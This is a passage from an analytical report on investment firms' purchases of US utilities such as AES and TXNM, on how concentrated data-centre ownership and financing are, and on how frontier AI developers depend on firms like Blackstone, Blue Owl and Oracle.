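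Indiana's utility commission had no vote on the sale of AES Indiana's parent company, even though AES Indiana supplies Indianapolis with electricity. The commission still regulates the utility's rates, but it has no authority over the sale of a utility's parent company. Kerwin Olson of the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition wants state legislators to give it that authority.

Olson's group, Public Citizen and Private Equity Stakeholder Project had protested to FERC. The independent monitor of PJM, the regional electricity market that includes AES Ohio, also warned that the purchase could increase market power, according to Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Trump admin greenlights BlackRock utility expansion amid rate hikes* (2026). Market power is the ability to raise prices, for example by keeping some plants idle so that others earn more. That concern applies to AES's independent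 plants as well as its utilities, and would exist even if BlackRock owned no data centres.

The buyers paid entirely with equity, so they did not fund the purchase by adding debt to AES, a practice often criticised in private equity takeovers. AES expects the sale to have no effect on customers' rates.

**TXNM Energy.** Blackstone's offer for TXNM, the parent of New Mexico's largest electric utility, PNM, is worth $11.5 billion. TXNM serves 800,000 customers in New Mexico and Texas. After the companies announced the deal, Blackstone bought $400 million of new TXNM shares without asking the state for approval. New Mexico's commission found in July 2026 that this broke state law, ordered the companies to reverse the purchase and fined them $300,000, the legal maximum (Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Regulators Order Blackstone, TXNM to Reverse Illegal Stock Transaction* (2026)).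 The fine was less than 0.1% of the transaction. The commission also paused its review of the deal, and this delay hurt the companies more than the fine.

They reversed the share sale in August and extended their agreement to May 2027. The state's Department of Justice then asked about possible indirect costs to customers, as Wilden (2026), in *Blackstone-TXNM deal faces fresh questions from New Mexico DOJ*, reports. On 15 September Blackstone improved its offer, which Davis (2026), in *Blackstone to offer $300 million in incentives, more transparency in new bid*, describes:

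- more than $300 million in benefits, including $220 million of credits on customers' bills over nearly ten years
- a nine-member board for PNM with at least five independent directors from New Mexico
- financial reports to the commission, to replace many that PNM would no longer file as part of a listed company

The companies asked for new hearings to begin in February 2027. New Mexico's regulator is the only one still considering the purchase, and these terms remain proposals until it accepts them.

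In July the same commission approved a private equity purchase, Bernhard Capital's $1.25 billion acquisition of New Mexico Gas Company, by two votes to one. It required a freeze on base rates until early 2028, according to KSFR's *New Mexico utility regulators approve NM Gas Co sale* (2026). The gas company's customers were to get $22.4 million in incentives. Blackstone's bill credits are nearly ten times as large, but both amounts are a little under 2% of the purchase price in their respective deals.

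### Whether private owners bring needed capital

The buyers mainly argue that utilities must build more than their existing shareholders can easily fund. PNM has said it needs large investment to meet New Mexico's zero-carbon goals, and Blackstone's plan includes $5 billion for the grid over ten years. AES's chairman, Andrés Gluski, made a similar argument, citing customers' growing demand for power.

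The argument has some force, since a private owner can reinvest profits that a listed utility's shareholders would expect as dividends. But the $10.7 billion for AES's shares went to the previous shareholders rather than into construction, so the benefit depends on how much the new owners invest from now on. Customers also repay that investment, with a return. If half of the $5 billion for New Mexico is equity and the commission allows a 10% return on it, the owners will eventually earn about $250 million a year, while the promised bill credits come to about $22 million a year. The credits are therefore small compared with what customers will pay for new construction. A listed company that built the same lines could charge for them too, so the comparison does not prove that Blackstone's ownership would cost customers more.

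### When one firm owns the utility and the data centre

Blackstone owns the data-centre company QTS and is seeking to buy the utility company TXNM. BlackRock's GIP is a part-owner of the data-centre companies Aligned and CyrusOne and of the utility companies ALLETE and AES. If one of these data-centre companies builds in the territory of a utility with the same owner, that owner could profit from having the utility favour the data-centre company.

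The utility could charge the data centre too little and recover the difference from other customers, or connect it ahead of a rival. The place in the queue probably matters more. The $1 billion building in the earlier examples has about 67 megawatts of capacity. If it used 90% of that, a discount of $10 per megawatt-hour would save about $5 million a year, and much of the saving would normally go to the tenant, who pays for the power. Connecting the building a year earlier would let the owner start collecting $90 million in annual rent a year sooner.

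Each purchase is funded by different investors, which removes some of an investment firm's temptation to use its utility to help its data centres. CalPERS has invested in AES and would lose money if AES gave up income to help Aligned. It would have less reason to object if households paid for that help, or if a rival data centre had to wait. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project bases its argument on this overlap of ownership, and its August 2026 article names no utility that has favoured its owner's data centre.

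Several rules restrict such favours. State utility laws generally forbid unreasonable preferences between customers, and commissions can refuse to let a utility recover improper costs through its rates. Minnesota law also requires very large data centres to pay the full cost of their electric service. Minnesota Power is due to supply such a data centre in Hermantown under a proposed contract that the state commission is reviewing. The company says the project is unrelated to its rate request and expects the project to benefit other customers.

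These rules work best against a cheap rate, because the commission can compare a contract's price with the cost of service. A rival developer's slow connection is harder to challenge, because the utility can blame the delay on an engineering study or a missing transformer, and the rival may be unable to prove otherwise. The independent board that Blackstone has offered New Mexico could help if its independent directors had to approve connections and contracts for Blackstone's own data centres, but the directors' usefulness would depend on who appoints and can remove them.

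## How much capacity the firms hold and how concentrated it is

The firms buying power companies also publish very large totals for their data centre capacity. Much of the capacity they count is unfinished, because a firm can start counting a site at any stage from securing the land to switching on the machines.

### What each firm holds

The table's second column uses the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's figures for the American companies that each firm controls, alone or with partners. CyrusOne appears twice because KKR and BlackRock share it.

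| Firm | Operating in the United States, 2025 | Larger totals that include unfinished sites | Hoped-for projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | 811 MW (QTS) | $185 billion of data centres worldwide, July 2026 | $160 billion, April 2026 |
| Blue Owl | 410 MW (Stack) | nearly 14 GW "leased and owned", October 2026 | 21 GW |
| DigitalBridge | 1,303 MW (DataBank, Switch and Vantage) | a 1.4 GW Vantage campus in Texas | no total |
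| BlackRock | 1,222 MW (Aligned and CyrusOne) | Aligned's 6.4 GW, partly still in planning; 1 GW in El Paso | no total |
| KKR | 674 MW (CyrusOne) | no total | Helix, with more than $10 billion committed |
| Brookfield | 229 MW (Centersquare) | no total | no total |
| Apollo | 183 MW (TierPoint) | no total | no total |

Blackstone (2026) told investors in July that its data centres, including those under construction, were worth $185 billion, up from $130 billion at the start of the year. The total could double over the next few years if it completes its pipeline.

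Two Blackstone figures allow a rough conversion from dollars to capacity. In a client talk published in May, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, equated six gigawatts of new leases with $100 billion of data centres, or about $16.7 million a megawatt (Blackstone 2026). The prospectus for Blackstone's listed trust uses an assumed cost of $15 million a megawatt. At those prices, $185 billion would buy 11 or 12 gigawatts. QTS, Blackstone's main American data-centre company, had less than a tenth of that in operation in 2025, though Blackstone also owns data centres in Asia and Europe.

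QTS has more than five gigawatts under contract with customers, according to CommercialSearch's *Blackstone’s QTS to Secure $870M Refi*. The documents behind its loans give a firmer idea of what is finished. The rating agency KBRA (2026) describes 12 completed and fully leased QTS data centres totalling 493.5 megawatts, an average of 41 each. Industrial Info Resources' *Blackstone Upbeat on Long-Term Outlook for U.S. Data Centers* puts Blackstone's active and proposed American projects at nearly $150 billion. This outside count supports the general scale of Blackstone's claims, but proposed projects may never be built.

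Blue Owl's total is even harder to interpret. EconoTimes reports that the firm has more than 130 data centres in operation or under construction, with close to 14 gigawatts of leased and owned capacity and another 21 gigawatts in its pipeline. If the 14 gigawatts are all at those sites, they average more than 100 megawatts each. Stack's 35 American data centres averaged 12 megawatts in 2025, so most of Blue Owl's capacity must be in very large new campuses such as Hyperion, where Meta decides how the space is used.

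A single project can quickly change the ranking. In late 2025, DigitalBridge (2025) told investors that Vantage had announced Frontier, a $25 billion, 1.4-gigawatt campus in Texas. That is more capacity than DataBank, Switch and Vantage together had operating in the United States. DigitalBridge also promoted its "power bank", the electricity supply it has secured for future sites. This reserve helps it win tenants, but it adds no computing capacity until the data centres are built.

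Apollo and Brookfield look small in the table because it covers only ownership of working data centres. Apollo's largest role in AI is as a lender, and it also owns a developer, Stream Data Centers.

### Why the totals disagree

MSCI's *The Rise and Concentration Risk of Data Centers in Private Markets* (2026) found that the world's closed-end private funds had $122 billion of data-centre holdings in the third quarter of 2025. A few months later, Blackstone alone reported $130 billion, though the two figures can both be right.

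MSCI, a financial data company, measured net asset value, the value of the funds' stakes after subtracting debt. Blackstone's $185 billion total almost certainly includes debt, because it would be hard to reach that figure with investors' money alone. Its whole infrastructure business manages only $90 billion, and its largest property fund for individuals has $57 billion of net assets, with data centres making up 27% of the portfolio. Other Blackstone funds also own data centres, but they are unlikely to close the gap without debt. A building worth $1 billion with a $600 million loan adds $1 billion to a total like Blackstone's and $400 million to one like MSCI's.

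The two also cover different funds. A closed-end fund raises a fixed sum and returns it after some years, whereas a perpetual fund has no end date. Blackstone holds many of its data centres in perpetual funds, which MSCI left out. But MSCI's 584 holdings also include cloud providers, network companies and software firms. The 200 that operate data centres account for $81.5 billion. If debt financed 60% of the value of those data centres, they would be worth about $204 billion.

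Dollar totals can also rise without any new construction. During 2023 and 2024, investors put $26 billion into the holdings that MSCI tracks, the holdings gained $29 billion in value, and the funds paid out $22 billion. The net increase was $33 billion, and higher valuations contributed more to it than new money. Blackstone reported that QTS was the firm's largest source of gains in the second quarter of 2026, so some of the $55 billion that Blackstone added in half a year must reflect higher valuations of sites it already had.

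A firm's assets under management can understate its role in data centres. Digital infrastructure was only about 6% of the assets Blue Owl managed in April 2026, according to its *1Q26 Earnings Call* (2026). Yet by then the firm had taken a critical role in four data-centre projects of more than $10 billion each, all announced in less than 18 months. It can take part in projects this large because lenders cover most of the cost.

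Even capacity figures in megawatts are inconsistent. CBRE counted 5.99 gigawatts under construction at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 gigawatts a year earlier (Walter-Warner, 2026, *Blackstone lays more groundwork for data center REIT*). Blue Owl's 14 gigawatts is more than twice that total. CBRE probably leaves out many of the campuses that developers are building for a single hyperscaler, while Blue Owl may count leased space before construction starts. Dividing one firm's total by another organisation's estimate of the market would not give a meaningful share.

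### The 25 largest American owners

The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's table comes closest to a fair comparison of companies on one measure, because it gives the working computing capacity of the 25 largest American owners in 2025. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index turns those figures into a single measure of concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The index is 10,000 for a market with one company and 100 for a market with 100 equal companies. American antitrust agencies generally describe a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that.

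Together, the 25 companies have 14,084 megawatts. Amazon's 2,300 megawatts are 16.3% of the total, and squaring that share gives 267 points. The last column corrects the campaign group's list of private equity owners by leaving out the two companies that investment firms do not control.

| Company | Megawatts | Share | Points | Investment firms in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2,300 | 16.3% | 267 | |
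| Meta | 1,500 | 10.7% | 113 | |
| Microsoft | 1,200 | 8.5% | 73 | |
| Equinix | 995 | 7.1% | 50 | |
| QTS | 811 | 5.8% | 33 | Blackstone |
| Digital Realty | 686 | 4.9% | 24 | |
| CyrusOne | 674 | 4.8% | 23 | KKR, BlackRock |
| Aligned | 548 | 3.9% | 15 | BlackRock and partners |
| DataBank | 544 | 3.9% | 15 | DigitalBridge and partners |
| Google | 508 | 3.6% | 13 | |
| Oracle | 470 | 3.3% | 11 | |
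| Switch | 445 | 3.2% | 10 | DigitalBridge, IFM |
| Stack | 410 | 2.9% | 8 | Blue Owl |
| CoreSite | 331 | 2.4% | 6 | |
| NTT | 322 | 2.3% | 5 | |
| Vantage | 314 | 2.2% | 5 | DigitalBridge, Silver Lake and partners |
| CloudHQ | 260 | 1.8% | 3 | |
| Hut 8 | 240 | 1.7% | 3 | |
| Iron Mountain | 233 | 1.7% | 3 | |
| Cipher Mining | 231 | 1.6% | 3 | |
| Centersquare | 229 | 1.6% | 3 | Brookfield |
| Flexential | 228 | 1.6% | 3 | Morgan Stanley, GI Partners |
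| CoreWeave | 212 | 1.5% | 2 | |
| Sabey | 210 | 1.5% | 2 | |
| TierPoint | 183 | 1.3% | 2 | Apollo |

The index is 694, well below the threshold for moderate concentration. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft account for 453 of those points, so most of the concentration comes from technology companies.

Investment firms control ten of the companies, which together have 31% of the capacity. The campaign group's list also includes Digital Realty and CoreSite, which would raise the share to 38%. Blackstone would have 1,497 megawatts, almost as much as Meta, if it were credited with all of Digital Realty and not just its share of three buildings.

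The table has weaknesses that affect the index in different directions. One is that it leaves out smaller owners. The 25 companies run 990 data centres, while S&P Global (2026) counts 2,615 in operation across the country. Including the rest would lower the index, though probably not by much, since most are small. CoStar's *Blackstone's QTS breaks its own record for largest CMBS data center refinancing* cites the property firm JLL's estimate of 15.5 gigawatts for all of North America in mid-2025. Using that total, the index would be about 575 to 585.

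The figures for the hyperscalers are a more serious concern, because these companies rarely publish the size of each site, and 508 megawatts looks low for Google. If the five hyperscalers in the table had twice the capacity shown, the market would be more concentrated, with an index of about 1,050, and the investment firms' share would fall to 22%.

### Grouping companies by shared investor

The basic calculation treats Switch and Vantage as rivals, although DigitalBridge has a large stake in both. If DigitalBridge discouraged them from competing, counting them as one company would make more sense.

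The next table groups the companies in stages. It also repeats the calculation without Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, for reasons explained below.

| Companies counted as one | Index, all 25 owners | Index, without the five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 694 | 655 |
| DataBank, Switch and Vantage | 750 | 824 |
| The same three; also Aligned with CyrusOne | 787 | 936 |
| All five of those companies together | 947 | 1,421 |
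| All ten that investment firms control | 1,547 | 3,231 |

Counting the companies that DigitalBridge partly owns as one owner, and those that BlackRock partly owns as another, raises the index for all 25 owners by only 93 points. Each group would have about 9% of the capacity, roughly the same as Microsoft.

The case for combining all five companies is weak. It rests on Pantheon Infrastructure's stakes in CyrusOne and Vantage, which connect BlackRock's group to DigitalBridge's. An investor with small stakes in two companies cannot normally make them act together. Even if all five are combined, the index for all owners stays below 1,000.

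The full market would become moderately concentrated only if all ten companies acted as a single company. That would require something close to a cartel among Blackstone, BlackRock, KKR, DigitalBridge, Blue Owl, Brookfield, Apollo and several others. These firms share some investments, but they also bid against each other for sites and tenants.

Shared ownership matters more to the people whose money is invested. MSCI found that 13.6% of data-centre companies had investors from more than one type of fund. A pension fund might put money into an infrastructure fund and a property fund to spread its risk, then find that both own the same data-centre company. MSCI's warning is about this kind of concentration, in which investments that look diversified all depend on demand for computing. A pension fund can be badly exposed this way even when a developer has dozens of landlords to choose from.

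### Renting a building

The 694 figure covers only the ownership of working data centres of every kind in the United States, but an AI developer looking for space faces a different market.

Hyperscalers such as Microsoft rent out computing, but they do not ordinarily rent out empty buildings that a customer such as OpenAI could fill with its own chips. A customer that wants a building has to rent from one of the other 20 companies in the table. Together those companies have 8,106 megawatts, and investment firms control 54% of it.

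The index for these 20 companies is 655, slightly lower than for the full list, because it excludes the hyperscalers, which are the biggest owners. But grouping companies by investor now has a much larger effect. Counting DigitalBridge's three companies as one and BlackRock's two as another raises the index to 936, close to the threshold for moderate concentration. DigitalBridge's group would have 16% of the capacity and BlackRock's 15%, ahead of Equinix with 12% and QTS with 10%.

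This market still looks fairly open, but a developer that needs hundreds of megawatts at one site could have far fewer options. The average data centre in the table has only 14 megawatts, and many serve banks, retailers and ordinary websites. DataBank, for example, divides its 544 megawatts among 74 buildings. A company training a frontier model could not replace a gigawatt campus by renting small spaces in dozens of cities.

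### Large AI campuses

No comparable table gives the owner of every large AI campus, but the biggest projects with outside equity show which firms recur.

| Campus | Announced cost | Main investment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | $27 billion | Blue Owl |
| Frontier, Texas | $25 billion | DigitalBridge, through Vantage |
| Saline Township, Michigan | $16 billion | Blackstone |
| El Paso, Texas | $14 billion | BlackRock |
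| Amazon campus developed by Stack | $12 billion | Blue Owl |

Blackstone is to be the majority equity investor in the Michigan campus, which is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. The Information reported that Blue Owl was also in talks with the developer Crusoe to fund a third phase of Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas. That phase would bring the site's capacity to 1.9 gigawatts.

If each project's full cost is assigned to the firm named beside it, Blue Owl has 41% of the $94 billion total and the index is about 2,900. A real market with that index would be highly concentrated, but these five projects were chosen because an investment firm has a major role in them. They exclude the sites that hyperscalers fund themselves, which are much larger in total. The five largest technology budgets for 2026 total up to $828 billion, and by Jensen Huang's estimate of how a site's cost divides,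 about $240 billion of that would go to land, power and buildings. That $240 billion is more than twice the cost of all five campuses, which will take several years to build.

A firm that owns a data centre campus may not own the chips in it. Gray expected Blackstone's six gigawatts of new leases to involve $100 billion of data centres and another $200 billion of chips, which the hyperscalers would buy.

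Investment firms own or finance some chips directly, but their position in chips is much weaker than that of the technology companies. The equipment for xAI, the first round of Broadcom's platform and Blackstone's initial commitment to its venture with Google come to about $45 billion. This is less than a tenth of what the five technology companies would spend on computing equipment in 2026, again using Huang's proportions.

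### Capacity under construction

The investment firms' share of data centre buildings could grow quickly. Gray's six gigawatts of leases for 2026 equal more than 40% of the capacity the 25 largest owners had in operation in 2025. S&P Global counted 265 American data centres under construction in the third quarter of 2025 and another 1,108 planned, but these counts are a poor guide to computing capacity because one data centre may have 100 times the capacity of another.

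As a rough projection, if QTS reaches the five gigawatts it has under contract, Aligned its 6.4 gigawatts and Blue Owl its 14 gigawatts, the concentration of capacity would depend on how much the other 22 companies in the table grow over the same period.

| Growth of the other 22 companies | Blue Owl's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1,930 |
| Capacity doubles | 28% | 1,250 |
| Capacity triples | 22% | 970 |

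The first row is unrealistic because hyperscalers are expanding faster than almost anyone. At $55 billion a gigawatt, $828 billion would pay for about 15 gigawatts of complete sites, more than the 25 companies' entire capacity in 2025. Some of the money will go into leased buildings and sites abroad, but tripling over several years is plausible. The projection also overstates Blue Owl's share by treating all its capacity as American and by counting Hyperion as Blue Owl's rather than Meta's. Concentration in buildings could therefore rise from its present low level, but only very uneven growth would push the market far past 1,000.

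### Outside financing

The same firms appear most often in financing. In 2025 Blue Owl put at least $5.6 billion of equity into data centres and raised $64 billion of debt for those projects, according to internal figures that The Information obtained. Equity, the part that brings ownership, was only about 8% of the total.

For large chip financings, the index is very high. CoreWeave's first two loans, the xAI lease, the Google venture and the first Broadcom round total $53.3 billion. The firms have not published the split for every deal. If Apollo and Blackstone each provided half of the Broadcom round, and Blackstone and Magnetar split the CoreWeave loans equally, the index is about 4,300. Assigning the whole Broadcom round to Apollo, which led it, raises the index to about 5,600.

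These figures depend on a handful of deals, one of them much bigger than the rest, and they leave out banks, public bonds and smaller chip loans. Borrowers had raised at least $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October. The $35 billion Broadcom round is about 5% of that, so a single lender that had provided all of it would add only 26 points to the index. Private financing for a customer like Anthropic is therefore highly concentrated, while the wider debt market is not. Meta can easily move between private financing and the wider market, but a young neocloud may have no access to the public bond market.

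An index for each market also does not capture firms' activity across several markets. Blackstone owns QTS, lends against chips, manages a trust that buys finished data centres, invests in power and holds shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its finance chief, Michael Chae, said in July that almost every business at the firm could now provide capital for AI. BlackRock has bought bonds in Blue Owl's Hyperion project while owning part of Aligned, one of Stack's competitors. A firm with a modest share of each market may know far more about a developer's plans, and have more ways to influence them, than its share of working megawatts suggests.

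## Which frontier AI developers depend on which firms

A firm with a small share of the national market can still supply much of the compute one developer uses. A developer's dependence on a firm is the share of its usable compute that it would lose or receive late if the firm failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which takes the figure from an OpenAI memo to investors about its rival. Amazon's campus in Indiana had more than 600 megawatts, so a failure there would have cut off over 40% of Anthropic's compute.

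A developer depends directly on a firm it has a contract with, as Anthropic does with Amazon, and indirectly on the firms its cloud provider relies on. OpenAI gets its computing at the Frontier campus in Texas from Oracle, which needs Vantage to finish the buildings and VoltaGrid to supply the power. Any of these three firms could delay the whole campus, so each is assigned a 100% share of it, and the shares for one site can add up to far more than 100%.

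AI developers depend on investment firms most before a site is finished. A lender that stops advancing money halfway through can delay construction, but it has little power once the borrower has spent the loan. A tenant also normally keeps its lease if the owner of a finished building goes bankrupt.

### The main sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers the seven American sites of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists the partners at Abilene. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reproduces Epoch AI's estimates for other developers' sites.

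The table gives the power available to computing equipment for sites already running, and the power of the whole site for unfinished Stargate sites. The whole-site figure is usually about 40% higher. Abilene, for example, has 824 megawatts for computing and 1,154 in total. "Not listed" means the detail is missing from these records, which rarely include lenders' names.

| Developer | Site | Capacity | Builder or operator | Building owner | Chip owner | Main lenders | Status, early December 2026 |
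|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Crusoe | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure are partners; shares not listed | Oracle | not listed | running |
| OpenAI | Frontier, Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW planned | Vantage | Vantage | Oracle | not listed | under construction |
| OpenAI | Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW planned | Stack | not listed; Blue Owl owns Stack | Oracle | not listed | under construction |
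| OpenAI | Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW planned | Vantage | Vantage | Oracle | not listed | under construction |
| OpenAI | Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW planned | Related Digital | Blackstone as majority investor | Oracle | not listed | under construction |
| OpenAI | Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW planned | SB Energy | SB Energy | SoftBank | not listed | under construction |
| OpenAI | Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW planned | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | not listed | only land clearing visible in April |
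| OpenAI (likely) and Microsoft | Fairwater, Georgia and Wisconsin | 1,005 MW | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | not listed | running, expanding |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | not listed | running, expanding |
| Anthropic | Lake Mariner, New York, and four other sites | more than 1 GW | Fluidstack | TeraWulf at Lake Mariner | special-purpose vehicle | Apollo and Blackstone for the chips | Anthropic's first dedicated site opened in 2026 |
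| xAI and Anthropic | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | xAI | xAI | xAI | not listed | running, expanding |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta | Meta | not listed | running, expanding |
| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | $27 billion of buildings | Meta | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta | Pimco, BlackRock | under construction |
| Meta | El Paso, Texas | 1 GW planned | Meta | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta | not listed | due to open from 2028 |
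| Google | Pryor, Oklahoma | 368 MW | Google | Google | Google | not listed | running |

The largest sites are growing so fast that their ranking changes within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which puts that site first.

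Any such table omits much of the capacity developers have contracted. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts by October 2026, but could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites. For the rest, at least a third of the total, outsiders cannot tell whether there is a landlord yet or who it is.

### OpenAI

The seven Stargate sites add up to about 9.6 gigawatts. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a further lease in August, from SoftBank's energy subsidiary, that would double this total. The next table shows how much of the planned capacity each firm could delay, with and without the new campus.

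| Firm | Role | Share of the seven sites | Share with the SB Energy campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | owns the chips at five sites | 84% | 41% |
| Blue Owl | owns Stack; partner at Abilene | 35% | 17% |
| Vantage | builds two sites | 34% | 17% |
| SoftBank | builds two sites and the new campus | 16% | 59% |
| Blackstone | majority investor at Saline Township | 15% | 7% |
| Crusoe | builds Abilene | 13% | 6% |

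OpenAI depends most on technology companies. Oracle is the main one today, with a 41% share that would be higher if it also supplied chips at the new campus. SoftBank would overtake Oracle if SB Energy completes all 10 gigawatts. SoftBank also has a stake in Vantage through DigitalBridge. Counting Vantage's two sites would raise SoftBank's share to about three-quarters but overstate its power, because Vantage has several other large owners.

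Blackstone has a similar indirect link to Frontier through its shares in VoltaGrid. VoltaGrid's first permit there covered less than half of the power the campus needs, according to Thomas (2026) in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. In November Texas approved 620 gas engines totalling 2,582 megawatts. If VoltaGrid failed to install them, Frontier would open late even if its buildings were finished and its chips were on order. Counting Frontier would raise Blackstone's share of the seven sites from 15% to 35%, but owning shares in VoltaGrid does not necessarily give Blackstone control over how VoltaGrid performs.

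Abilene is the only one of the seven that matters for the compute OpenAI can use now. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including 206 megawatts at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two of the campus's eight buildings started running around 1 November 2026, which brings Abilene's growth since the end of 2025 to 618 megawatts. Unless OpenAI has given up capacity elsewhere, Abilene supplies at most a third of its compute. The rest comes mainly from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle's other data centres.

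OpenAI has also shown that it can turn down a site. It had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the planned expansion to other locations, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 megawatts from Crusoe.

### Anthropic

Anthropic owns almost none of its compute. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

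Anthropic's IPO filing roughly shows which firms it relies on. The table combines the minimum cloud commitments in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, with the SpaceX and leasing figures in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic Direct is the company's programme for leasing chips itself and putting them in data centres that partners run for it.

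| Supplier | Commitment | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Leases under Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion | 24% |
| Google | $121.3 billion | 23% |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 23% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 21% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 9% |

These figures are in dollars, not gigawatts, and the contracts run for different periods. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's categories overlap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a much larger total for all purchase and lease obligations, so the five rows omit much of it.

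Anthropic looks less dependent on any one supplier than OpenAI is on Oracle, but it relies on Google more than Google's 23% share suggests, because the chips that Broadcom supplies under Anthropic Direct are Google's TPUs. If all the Direct leases were for TPUs, a Google failure could affect nearly half of the commitments in the table.

The SpaceX capacity is the easiest for Anthropic to lose. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), and SpaceX's own AI business, xAI, competes with Anthropic. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Even if Anthropic paid that, it might not get replacement capacity quickly enough, because it normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Anthropic has built software that moves work between different chips and clouds, but this helps only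 if another cloud has room.

Investment firms participate mainly through Anthropic Direct. The Broadcom platform's first round, which Apollo led with Blackstone, finances slightly more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and a second deal in October covers about 1.5 gigawatts. The two deals make up about a sixth of the 15 gigawatts Anthropic has contracted.

Blackstone is helping to finance both deals. If it withdrew from the October deal before paying, up to 1.5 gigawatts, or 10% of Anthropic's contracted capacity, could arrive late. Blackstone is providing only 15% of the money, so another lender might be able to replace it without much delay.

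### xAI, Meta and Google

The other three developers mostly use data centres owned by their parent companies. xAI has enough capacity to rent some out. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the older Colossus 1, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists xAI, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the AI developer Reflection as users of the newer site.

xAI does lease some of its chips, from the Valor fund that borrowed from Apollo's funds. At the $25 billion a gigawatt that Nvidia earned on Grace Blackwell systems, the $5.4 billion of equipment would amount to about 0.2 gigawatts, a sixth of the capacity at Colossus 2. xAI also keeps chips of its own in a QTS building in Atlanta, according to Globaïa, which makes Blackstone its landlord there.

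Meta's case shows that an investment firm's ownership share is a poor measure of how much a developer depends on it. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of Hyperion, but bond investors put up most of the money at the start and Meta manages the construction, so a failure at Blue Owl would delay Meta less than the ownership figure suggests. Meta also rents some computing from outside. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a $12 billion agreement with the neocloud Nebius in March 2026.

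Google appears to depend least on investment firms. It owns large data centres, designs its own chips and supplies other developers. Its venture with Blackstone sells computing to outside customers, so the venture's failure would probably affect those customers before Google's own models. Google has not made public how it divides its capacity internally, and Epoch AI treats even Google DeepMind's use of the Pryor site as speculative.

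### Firms that serve rival developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing capacity from Microsoft and CoreWeave, so an outage or bankruptcy at either cloud company could disrupt both developers at once. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, competitors, customers and shareholders of Anthropic.

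The table is less complete for the investment firms' links to the five developers. It leaves out ordinary stock-market holdings in Google and Meta and may miss other small stakes.

| Firm | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | Saline Township; VoltaGrid; shares | chip loans; shares | QTS in Atlanta; shares in SpaceX | none known | chip venture |
| Apollo | possible Broadcom financing | led the first chip loan | led the loan for leased chips | none known | none known |
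| Blue Owl | Abilene; Stack's New Mexico site | none known | none known | Hyperion | none known |
| BlackRock | none known | shares bought in 2025 | shares bought in 2024 | El Paso; Hyperion bonds | none known |
| Brookfield | none known | shares | none known | none known | none known |

Blackstone has ties to four of the five developers, and Apollo may soon lend for three. BlackRock has ties to three, including Anthropic, which named its funds among the investors in a September 2025 funding round, and xAI, which named the firm in a December 2024 round. Converge Digest reports that Broadcom named both OpenAI and Anthropic among the intended users of the platform it launched with the two firms. OpenAI and Anthropic could then ask the same lenders to finance chips from the same designer.

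Few of these links involve a large share of a developer's current compute, but they give the firms a view of several competitors' plans. Blackstone, which became the majority investor at Saline Township after a change of backer, can follow when OpenAI's capacity there will be ready. It is also a lender on Anthropic's chips, so it has reason to follow Anthropic's deliveries and rent payments.

### Blackstone as shareholder and lender

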